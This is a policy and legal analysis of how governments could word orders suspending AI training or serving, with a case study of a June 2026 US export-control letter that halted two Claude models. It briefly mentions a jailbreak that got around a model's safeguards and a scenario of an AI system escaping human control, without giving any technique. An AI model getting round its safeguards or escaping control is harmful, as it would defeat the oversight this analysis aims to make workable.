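# Specifying the target of a government order to suspend AI compute

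## What a suspension order does and what it can name

A suspension order is a binding government instruction to temporarily stop some artificial intelligence (AI) computing. Governments would mostly want one in an emergency. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives two examples: a data centre running an AI system that has escaped human control, and a model that an attacker is using for a large cyberattack. Officials might also want to stop the training of a new model they expect to be dangerous.

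A suspension order needs an addressee and a target. The addressee is the person or company that receives the order and must carry it out. The target is what must stop, such as a customer's account, a data centre, a training run or a model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government addressed such an order to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in June 2026. The target was access to two of those models by any foreign national, including Anthropic employees who are foreign nationals.

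Choosing a target well takes some knowledge of how a model is built and how it reaches its users, because different companies control different steps and a company can only stop what it controls.

### How a model is trained

A large AI model is stored as a set of files that contain mostly weights, the numbers produced by training. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters (the weights) and its architecture, which specifies how to combine them into an answer. Anyone with both and enough chips can run the model.

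Training sets a model's weights. For a language model, the software feeds in a batch of text, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. It repeats this step with batch after batch. *HobbyLM* (2026), an account of a small model built on a hobby budget, describes 95,367 such steps, which took about 76 hours on four chips. Developers of the largest models run the same process on many thousands of chips. They measure the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal rule applies.

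The drafter of an order needs terms for the larger units that contain the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) defines a node as a single computer, which may contain several AI chips, and a cluster as a group of linked nodes that can work on a job together. A data centre houses clusters and supplies what they need to run. It can hold several clusters and serve many customers. A co-tenant is a customer whose work runs on the same infrastructure as the target of an order.

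The developer writes the training software, chooses the data, and starts and stops the job. The machines often belong to a provider, a company that rents out computing. The developer Arcee trained its largest Trinity model on 2,048 chips in a cluster managed by another company, Prime Intellect, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Arcee's engineers set an alarm to go off if three minutes passed without a completed training step. They also built the software to restart quickly after hardware failures, with backup nodes to take over. If a provider cut off a job like this under a government order without telling the developer, it would look much like a hardware failure, and the developer's engineers would naturally try to restart the job, perhaps somewhere else.

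They could do so because developers save checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model, during or after training, from which work can resume, so stopping a machine interrupts a training run but doesn't necessarily end it. Each checkpoint in *HobbyLM* held the weights and the optimizer state, a running record that the training software uses to decide how much to change each weight. The main phase of training stopped at step 81,062, and the last phase continued from the saved checkpoint with only the data changed. The project had already switched providers before training began, after every launch on the first one hung.

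The provider may also rely on another company to operate the building. The Decoder reported that at a complex in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe operates the facility, Oracle leases it for 15 years, and OpenAI uses the computing. In March 2026, Fortune reported that Crusoe would build two more AI buildings next to that campus for Microsoft, after OpenAI declined the project. An order to close "Crusoe's Abilene site" could therefore shut down Microsoft's work over something OpenAI had done.

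### How a model reaches its users

Serving a finished model means loading its weights onto machines and using them to answer requests. Engineers call this inference. A popular model runs as many identical copies at once, possibly in several countries.

Users almost always interact with what Sun and colleagues call a system, which combines one or more models with an interface and usually other parts such as content filters and standing instructions. Companies often call the whole system a "model", so an order that uses a product name may be unclear about which parts it covers. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority restricted ChatGPT over OpenAI's handling of personal data, including data used in training. The restriction applied to the service, which OpenAI restored after adding disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the disputed data may already have affected the model's weights,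 which the remedy did not change.

The company that serves a model may not be its developer. For example, business customers can reach Claude through several arrangements that look alike from outside. The descriptions below come from the documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and from two pages by Claude's developer, Anthropic, titled *Claude Platform on AWS* and *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*.

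| How the customer gets Claude | Whose infrastructure | Who operates the model |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic-managed | Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry, "hosted on Azure" | Microsoft's Azure cloud | Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry, "hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic | Anthropic |

These differences determine who can turn the model off. On Bedrock, AWS keeps each developer's models in dedicated accounts that the developer cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic would presumably have to ask AWS to stop a model there. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the model, and AWS handles login, access control and billing, much like a reseller, a company that sells access to a model that someone else runs. AWS could turn away the customers who come through it, but the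 model would stay available to everyone else.

Customers add copies of their own, which can end up in several places under several owners. Many customers fine-tune a model, training it a little further on their own data, which produces a derived model, one made by changing another model's weights. By default, Bedrock keeps a customised model in the account and region where the customer made it. The customer can, however, let other accounts copy it (AWS, *Share a model for another account to use*) and can copy some types to other regions (AWS, *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region*, 2026).

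Some developers go further and publish their weights for anyone to download, usually through a hosting site. The host can take the files down, which prevents new downloads from the site but doesn't affect copies people already have. Barnett and colleagues judge that preventing the use of powerful weights becomes very challenging once they are public.

### Matching the addressee to the target

An order can name a sensible target and still fail because the addressee has no way to stop it. Heim and colleagues examined what compute providers could do as of 2024. They judged cutting off a customer's account "highly feasible", since providers control the hardware and already cut off accounts routinely. A provider could not cut off one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, though the researchers thought further technical work might change this. A provider could probably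 tell from its ordinary technical records that a customer was doing large-scale training or inference, and could estimate how much computing the work had used.

That finding concerns providers that rent out machines for customers to use as they like. Heim and colleagues excluded services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider. AWS knows which Claude model it is running on Bedrock, but when it rents bare machines to a customer who loads weights onto them, it may have no idea which model those weights belong to. An order to "stop model M" could therefore be easy for one part of a cloud company to follow and impossible for another.

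The operator of the building has the least precise control, because it can only cut the power or the network connection and may know nothing about what the machines are doing. The developer has the most precise control over its own jobs and its own service, but it cannot control weights that other people have downloaded. A drafter who wants a model stopped everywhere may therefore need to address the order to several parties, even though it has a single target.

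Providers can also take milder measures than cutting a customer off. Heim and colleagues mention stopping only the suspicious job and reducing the compute a customer can use. Either might be enough for an order meant to allow a few days for an investigation.

### The four main targets

Most orders would name one of four things, or some combination of them.

- A customer account: the stop takes in harmless work that the customer runs under the same account, and misses whatever the customer runs under another name or with another provider.
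- A data centre or a cluster: the stop can hit co-tenants who have nothing to do with the danger, and misses a job that the developer restarts elsewhere from a checkpoint.
- A training run above a compute threshold: the stop catches big runs that pose no danger, and misses both small dangerous ones and any dangerous model whose training has already finished.
- A model wherever it runs: the stop takes the model away from every harmless user, and misses copies that nobody can find and altered versions that nobody recognises.

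How much is missed under the last of these depends mostly on how far the weights have spread. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system that exists only in data centres. They are unsure whether it is technically feasible to shut down one that has spread across personal computers, and the last resorts they list for further research include switching off parts of the electricity grid and disabling electronics across a wide area with electromagnetic pulse weapons. Such measures would do enormous harm to bystanders, which is a reason to act while there are still few copies.

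### What the order is meant to stop

An order that names only a model does not specify which activities must stop. The developer could be training the model, serving it to the public, using it inside the company, or storing it on disk, and the order may need to stop only one of these.

An order to stop training makes the most sense when the concern is a model that does not exist yet. Barnett and colleagues separate the power to restrict training from the powers to restrict inference and post-training (further training after a model's first long run), and they note that controls on training matter less once someone has trained the dangerous system. By then the harm comes from running it. If the concern is that customers are misusing a finished model, an order could stop service to users but still let the developer study and fix the problem.

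It is easy to overlook a developer's internal use of its model. Its staff, and software agents working for them, can run the model on the company's own machines before release and after the public has lost access. If the government fears that outsiders will misuse the model, it may let this internal use continue. If it fears that the model itself will do something harmful, or will speed up the development of an even stronger one, suspending only customer access would allow the most important use to continue.

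A freeze on stored weights applies to files rather than to a running process. It bars anyone from copying, moving, altering, loading or deleting them. Without a freeze, a company could obey an order to stop training and still send its latest checkpoint to an affiliate abroad the same day.

These activities overlap, and a loosely worded order can stop the wrong one. A half-trained checkpoint can often answer requests fairly well, so halting training may still leave a usable model. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model produces answers, software scores them, and the scores guide the next change to the weights. A ban on "running" the model would stop this training too, perhaps unintentionally. It would also be unclear whether a ban on "training" covers a customer's afternoon of fine-tuning.

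### An invented example: Company A

Company A is an invented developer, and its figures are illustrative. It is training a new one-trillion-parameter model on 24,000 chips rented from three providers: 12,000 from Provider X, 8,000 from Provider Y and 4,000 from Provider Z. Company A coordinates all the chips in a single training run across distant sites, which is called distributed training. The public can already use Company A's previous model through the company's own site and two clouds, and customers have fine-tuned it.

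Company A has nearly twelve times as many chips as Arcee used for its largest Trinity model. Its operation is still moderate compared with Abilene, where each of the eight planned buildings could hold up to 50,000 chips, according to The Decoder. The saved model is far easier to move than the hardware. A checkpoint of the one-billion-parameter *HobbyLM* model took up about 8.5 gigabytes. At the same ratio of bytes to parameters, one of Company A's checkpoints would be about 8.5 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive.

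Suppose a government wants Company A to stop. An order to Provider X that names Company A's account reaches half of the chips in the training run. An order to Company A that names the training run reaches all 24,000 chips if the company obeys, but leaves the previous model in service on the company's own site and both clouds. An order that names the previous model suspends that model but lets the new run continue, and whether the customers' fine-tuned versions must also be shut down depends on how the order treats derived models.

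## The US order of June 2026 against two Claude models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners, who were to use it to defend computer systems. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department restricted who could receive either one, and Anthropic turned both off for all customers worldwide.

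### From the first warning to the return of service

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon called government officials about it on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

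An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then phoned at 1 pm Eastern time on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without details. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) has a similar account from a source close to the company, and Fortune (2026) also placed the deadline before the export controls. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, instead ties the 90-minute deadline to the formal order, which doesn't fit the timing in the news reports.

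The binding order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, almost three hours after the informal deadline had passed. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm, so Anthropic took about four and a half hours to comply.

Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of organisations, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services on 1 July. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry had also lost the model, although Lutnick had written only to Anthropic, and the company promised to restore it there as quickly as possible.

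### What the letter covered

Bloomberg obtained the letter, and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints its story. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick made it unlawful to supply certain people without permission and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but he did not formally tell Anthropic to switch anything off. The letter worked as a suspension order because Anthropic had no licence and no quick way to tell those people apart from everyone else.

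The order's target combined two named models with a class of recipients, which export law defines more narrowly than the news coverage suggested. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the order, explains that a "foreign person" is either someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or an organisation incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's public statement used the phrase "foreign national". Most readers would take that to include a French citizen with permanent residence in Ohio, whom the legal definition excludes.

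The words "any destination worldwide" add a restriction based on place. If using a model counts as exporting it, the restriction would seem to cover an American customer on a trip to France. Anthropic would then have had to check each user's location as well as their citizenship.

Lutnick's restriction did not cover chips, data centres or training runs. Anthropic could still train new models, and it kept serving its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). American staff could still use the two restricted models inside the company, but many foreign colleagues could not. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control covering foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

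### How a rule about nationality became a worldwide stop

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An IP address indicates a user's rough location but not their citizenship. A billing address doesn't establish citizenship either, since a company in Texas may employ engineers from a dozen countries. Because mistakes carried criminal penalties, the safe course was to cut off everyone.

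Anthropic could perhaps have kept a few customers whose staff it could vouch for, but the letter left no time to check them. Starting the order a week later, or exempting organisations that agreed to check their own staff, might have preserved some American use. The delay would have allowed several more days of foreign access, which is hard for a government to accept if it believes an attack could come at any moment.

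The group the order targeted also matched the danger poorly. Amazon's jailbreak would work for anyone who typed it in, including an American criminal, whom the order still allowed to use Fable 5. As written, the order therefore missed part of the risk that prompted it, and in practice it cut off many people who posed no risk.

The names in the order also did not match what needed fixing. In Sun and colleagues' terms, Fable 5 is a system, meaning a model together with its safeguards, and the jailbreak was a fault in the safeguards. Anthropic responded with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases and passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. An order aimed at the fault could have suspended Fable 5 "until the developer blocks the reported technique", which would have given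 Anthropic a test to meet.

### "Is informed" letters and deemed exports

Lutnick used a tool that the Commerce Department had developed for ordinary exports. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. BIS can privately notify one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. BIS does not have to publish a draft rule or invite comments first, so the requirement can apply the same day.

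Such letters usually concern physical goods and particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes their fairly regular use for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the chip designer Nvidia received some in 2025. A company told not to sell a certain chip to a particular Chinese buyer can check its orders for that buyer, whereas Anthropic had to sort users worldwide into two groups.

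Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The other is a regulation on military intelligence. The text published by BIS lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick cited that risk but applied the requirement to every foreign person, including British and Canadian users, a breadth that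 Mayer Brown's lawyers call unprecedented.

The restriction on foreigners inside the United States depends on the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's country. If an engineer in California shows controlled technical designs to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the law treats the designs as exported to India, even though they never left the United States. The rule covers a foreign Fable 5 user in Boston only if Anthropic likewise "releases" technology to that user by answering a question.

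### Whether remote use is an export

Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have been trying to control: the weights, the dangerous answers, and any access to the running model.

Weights fit export law best because they are a technical item that someone can copy and carry away. Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign staff but not ordinary users.

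The regulations could more plausibly apply to those users through the models' answers. They define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But the Harvard essay argues that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole without specifying which controlled items their answers would help anyone build. Most of what Fable 5 wrote presumably had nothing to do with controlled items.

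That leaves access itself, which Commerce's own past advice suggests is not an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown reports that the industry relies widely on those opinions and that they remained on the BIS website. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets text back and never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

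Commerce could answer that access gives away more than it seems to, because a foreign laboratory can use it for distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs. With enough outputs, the laboratory can reproduce some of the original's capabilities without copying its weights, and Anthropic has often complained of this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters with the treatment of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can, with effort, work backwards from object code to the source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with a model one.

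The case against Commerce looks stronger on the access question, mainly because it would have to abandon a position it had held for years. Rozenshtein, writing before the full letter was public, still found the legal framework plausible on its face. Legion LegalTech, a US legal-technology company that had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, arguing partly that it exceeded the government's powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

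The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would settle part of this by letting BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the order (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The summary on Congress Docket defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a different location. That could cover a foreign student in Boston whose questions go to a data centre in Virginia. Critics of the order cite the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked this power, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to grant it.

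The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. The Senate has its own version, S. 3519. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the think tank IAPS considers that version's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. On 3 December 2026 the committee's chair, Tim Scott, signalled support for adding a group of bills on chip sales to China to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). It is unclear whether the Remote Access Security Act is one of them. Even if it became law, Commerce would still have to show that an AI model is an item under the export rules, which Mayer Brown's lawyers regard as itself a new claim.

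### How dangerous the jailbreak was

The government argued that a trusted company had shown how to jailbreak a dangerous model and that Anthropic would not act. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused. Officials told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless and had dismissed their first concerns. One official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

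Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, but said that "is informed" letters do not require such a review.

Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only a few minor software flaws, all previously known. It argued that a company cannot make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt every new release. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. Anthropic agreed that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, with clear standards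 and technical evidence.

Anthropic's later tests supported much of this. Several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement didn't mention. All eight other models it tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. According to Anthropic, researchers at Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

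Anthropic had the better evidence about the jailbreak itself, although much of it came from the company's own testing. The government's better argument rests on what it could have known on 12 June: a way around the safeguards had appeared within days of release, Anthropic itself said the underlying model was better at cyberattacks than any other, and nobody could be sure that the next jailbreak would be as harmless. Those facts could justify a short pause while experts examined the report. They do less to explain why Lutnick set no end date and gave Anthropic no specific fault to correct.

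The choice of company also raised suspicions. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. The Cato Institute countered that other laboratories offered models with advanced cyber abilities and that a rule should treat similar cases the same way. Some observers saw the order as further punishment of a company that the Pentagon had already designated a supply-chain risk.

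### What users lost

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. They lost access on a Friday night without notice, and business customers had no part in the talks about restoring it. Customers could switch to Opus 4.8, which reduced the disruption for many, but companies with products built around Fable 5 had to adapt and retest them. Spencer Fane's lawyers observe that many contracts do not clearly cover an 18-day stop, which is too long for the credits that cover a brief outage and may be too short to let a customer terminate.

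The order cut off some organisations that were using Mythos 5 for defence. The model was meant to help trusted organisations find weaknesses in their systems before attackers did, and allied countries lost that help too. The later release went to American institutions first, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported frustration among European officials at depending on decisions made in Washington.

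In a letter of 3 August, five senators argued that customers who fear sudden suspensions will avoid building on American models and turn to Chinese ones (U.S. Senate, 2026). Their evidence was thin. It rested partly on a rise in one Chinese AI laboratory's share price, which roughly doubled after the order. Customers still have the incentive the senators describe, and another such order would strengthen it.

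The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the restored product is slightly less useful to some users.

### How the later letters narrowed the target

Lutnick restored access in two steps.

| Letter | Models still controlled | Who could receive them without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | US persons inside the United States |
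| 26 June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | As before; for Mythos 5, also the entities in Annex A, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | None | Everyone |

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick called the controlled models "Covered Models" and listed the permitted recipients separately, in Annex A. Semafor counted more than 100 US institutions on the list, including major companies and government agencies. Because the list is separate, an official can add or remove a recipient without changing the rest of the order. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

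The annex also removed the practical obstacle that had caused the worldwide stop. Anthropic can check whether a request comes from a listed bank's account far more easily than it can check the user's citizenship. The exemption had to include the bank's foreign employees, because otherwise the bank would have had to separate users by citizenship, as Anthropic had. The annex also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff, which let them use Mythos 5 again.

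Although Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards than Fable 5, it became available again first. It had few users, so access could be limited to a list of trusted recipients. Such a list was impossible for Fable 5, which was meant for the whole public, so Fable 5 stayed unavailable until Anthropic had changed its safeguards to the government's satisfaction.

The letter of 30 June lifted the remaining controls in return for Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for its releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He did not define those circumstances or offer a hearing or appeal.

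Members of Congress had already asked for such criteria. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a letter of 18 June from two Democrats and two Republicans, asked Lutnick what would lead him to rescind the order and who would decide. In August, after the controls had ended, the five senators asked how the administration would distinguish an isolated jailbreak or a fixable weakness from an ability too dangerous to remain available to the public.

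## How precisely the law requires an order to be worded

A government can't fairly punish a company for disobeying an order it could not understand. Courts and legislatures have turned that idea into rules for injunctions, search warrants and orders to online services. Few of these rules bind an agency issuing an emergency suspension order, but a drafter can borrow from all of them.

### Injunctions and agency orders in the United States

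An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and anyone who disobeys it may be in contempt of court and face fines. Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (*Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*) requires every injunction to state its reasons, state its terms specifically, and describe "in reasonable detail" the acts it forbids or requires. The judge cannot describe those acts by referring to another document. A suspension order that followed this rule could not define its target as "the activities described in the threat assessment", which the provider's engineers may not be allowed to read.

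The U.S. Supreme Court's *Schmidt v. Lessard* (1974) dealt with an order that lacked such detail. A trial court had found Wisconsin's rules for committing mental patients to hospital unconstitutional, and in effect it told officials not to enforce "the present Wisconsin scheme". About six months later, the patient who had sued complained of many breaches, and both sides then asked the trial court to clarify its decision. The Supreme Court vacated the order because officials need to know exactly what conduct is unlawful and an appeals court cannot review an order without knowing its bounds.

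Vague wording can also defeat a penalty. In *Longshoremen v. Marine Trade Assn*, a judge fined a dockworkers' union $100,000 a day for a strike without explaining precisely which acts broke his order, and the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. A federal appeals court said in *Ford v. Kammerer* that people must obey an injunction even if the judge got the law wrong, but only as far as it reasonably specifies what they may not do.

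Rule 65(d) covers courts, but most suspension orders would come from an agency. The closest case on agency orders is *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, a 2018 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a data-security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The court held the order unenforceable because it was too imprecise. The judges imagined a hearing at which the FTC accused LabMD of leaving out some measure, and two equally qualified experts disagreed about whether a reasonable programme needed it. Nothing in the order would show which expert was right. The court applied the same standard of precision to agency orders as to injunctions, because breaching either can lead to severe penalties. At the time, the penalty for breaching an FTC order was up to $41,484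 per violation or per day.

The judges added that penalties for breaking an imprecise order may violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment. This reasoning could apply to a suspension order even where Rule 65(d) does not. However, the FTC had written its order after a full hearing, and a court may well accept less precise wording in an order that officials wrote overnight.

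### Who must obey besides the addressee

An injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them, if they have actual notice of it. A provider that knows a developer is under an injunction and helps it move the forbidden training run to new machines would probably be in active concert with it. It is less clear whether a provider that just keeps renting out the same machines would be.

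Judges want evidence before they extend an order to outsiders. In *One11 Imports v. NuOp* (2016), a company won an injunction against a rival's illuminated sign, then started telling shops to stop selling the sign. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *Judge Oetken preliminary injunction winner in trademark case cannot direct third party*, the judge held that the injunction did not permit this because the company had offered no evidence that the shops were in active concert with the rival.

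The judge in *McGraw Hill LLC v. Doe 1* removed wording that singled out service providers as bound by an injunction. The wording was unnecessary if the providers were in active concert, and if they were not, it would bind companies that had no chance to be heard.

The statute an agency uses, not Rule 65(d), determines whom its order can bind. It is still safer to name each provider in the order if the statute allows it, because a provider that has to work out whether it is "in concert" with its customer will consult its lawyers before it suspends any compute.

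### Search warrants

The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe "particularly" the place to be searched and the people or things to be seized (Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). The U.S. Supreme Court applied the amendment to a digital search in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a robbery at a credit union, police obtained a warrant for Google's location data on every phone within 150 metres, from half an hour before the crime to half an hour after it. The warrant then let officers choose which of those phones to examine more closely, and after that, whose names to demand.

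The Court held that this was a search and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was particular enough. It explained that particularity usually depends on the area and length of time a search covers. The warrant's first step fixed both, but the later steps gave officers almost no criteria for their choices. Justice Jackson wrote separately that she would have found those later steps unlawful. A suspension order has a similar weakness if it stops one named job and "any other job the Department may identify".

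Stopping a job is not a search, so the warrant rules probably don't govern an order that only suspends one. They become relevant if officials also want to inspect a developer's files or take its drives. Even then, the Court allows a search without a warrant when an emergency makes it reasonable.

### Two European models

Article 9 of the EU's Digital Services Act (European Parliament and Council, 2022) sets minimum contents for court and administrative orders that direct an online service to act against illegal content. An order must identify the issuing authority and the legal basis, explain why the content is illegal, and describe how the service and the affected user can challenge the order. It must also contain "clear information" that lets the service "identify and locate" the content, such as an exact web address. Its territorial scope must go no further than strictly necessary.

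The Act does not itself give anyone the power to issue such orders. It also applies to items of information, so it fits a training run poorly. It might cover an order to a hosting site to take down a file of weights, if publishing the file broke EU or national law. The web address would then identify the target well, but it would not cover copies hosted elsewhere.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026, according to the CADE Project's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules*. It lets judicial authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to hand over or preserve evidence for a criminal investigation. The regulation also covers cloud and hosting companies, according to it-daily's *EU E-Evidence Regulation Now Fully in Force*.

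The standard forms reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2018)225* have separate boxes for internet addresses (with the date, time and time zone), email addresses, phone numbers, device numbers, account names, the name of the service, and a time range. Times matter because an internet address can pass from one customer to another. The forms have no box for a training job, a cluster or a model, so an authority would have to put those under "Other". Under the form for handing over evidence, the provider does not have to preserve data that it cannot identify from the information given. An agency could copy these boxes and add the ones needed for AI computing.

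| Standard | What it governs | Does it bind an emergency agency order to suspend AI computing? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 65(d) | Injunctions from US federal courts | Not directly, though the Eleventh Circuit applied the same standard to an FTC order |
| US due process | Penalties imposed by US authorities | Yes, if the order carries penalties |
| Fourth Amendment | Searches and seizures by US officials | Only if officials also search or seize something, and with an exception for emergencies |
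| Digital Services Act, Article 9 | Orders by EU countries' authorities against illegal online content | Only if the target counts as illegal content |
| e-Evidence forms | Orders for evidence in EU criminal cases | No, they are only a pattern |

### Too vague or too narrow

A company that faces penalties under a vague order has good reason to stop more than the government wanted. If an order requires a provider to suspend "high-risk AI work", the provider may shut down a hospital's image-analysis job along with the intended target. A bolder company may carry on and argue later that the order did not clearly cover its work. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic named two models exactly, but Anthropic still stopped them worldwide because it could not tell which users the letter covered. Exact names help only if the recipient can match every part of the order to its records.

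A narrowly worded order is easier to obey, but the developer can also evade it more easily. If the order names only job 7731, for example, the developer can load that job's last checkpoint and continue the same work as job 7732.

Drafters often try to close this gap by adding "and any substantially similar activity". But if the developer's next run uses the same data for a model half the size, engineers would disagree about whether it is similar. The judges in *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* described this problem.

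Listing more things does not necessarily make an order specific enough. In a dispute between two makers of modular homes, a court barred one company from using the other's "copyrights, confidential information, trade secrets, or computer files". The injunction did not identify a single file, and the Seventh Circuit vacated it, as Filewrapper's *Injunction against use of plaintiff's copyrights and trade secrets too vague* (2008) recounts.

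Courts do allow some breadth. *7th Circuit allows nationwide injunction under Illinois consumer protection law* (Tushnet, 2025) cites the principle that injunctions may be "broad enough to be effective". The Supreme Court is now considering how far a court can go beyond an injunction's text, in a case brought by Apple. The 2021 injunction barred Apple from prohibiting app developers from steering users to other ways to pay (Epic Games, 2026). The later contempt order concerned the commission Apple charged on purchases outside its store, according to IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple's Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026). The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding.

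The question in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) is whether a court can punish a company for violating the "spirit" of an injunction whose text doesn't mention the conduct. Apple (2026) prefers the First Circuit's rule, under which the order must clearly forbid the precise conduct. If the Court adopts that rule, a developer that restarts a run under another name will have a better defence against an order that named only the old job.

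The phrase "substantially similar" is therefore of little use to a drafter. It may deter a cautious developer, which at least knows what its own runs have in common. A provider usually doesn't know, and could find out only by inspecting its customers' work. In the EU, an order to search all customers for similar work could also conflict with Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, which forbids general duties to monitor stored information. It is better to replace the phrase with facts the addressee can check.

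### Rewriting an order for Company A

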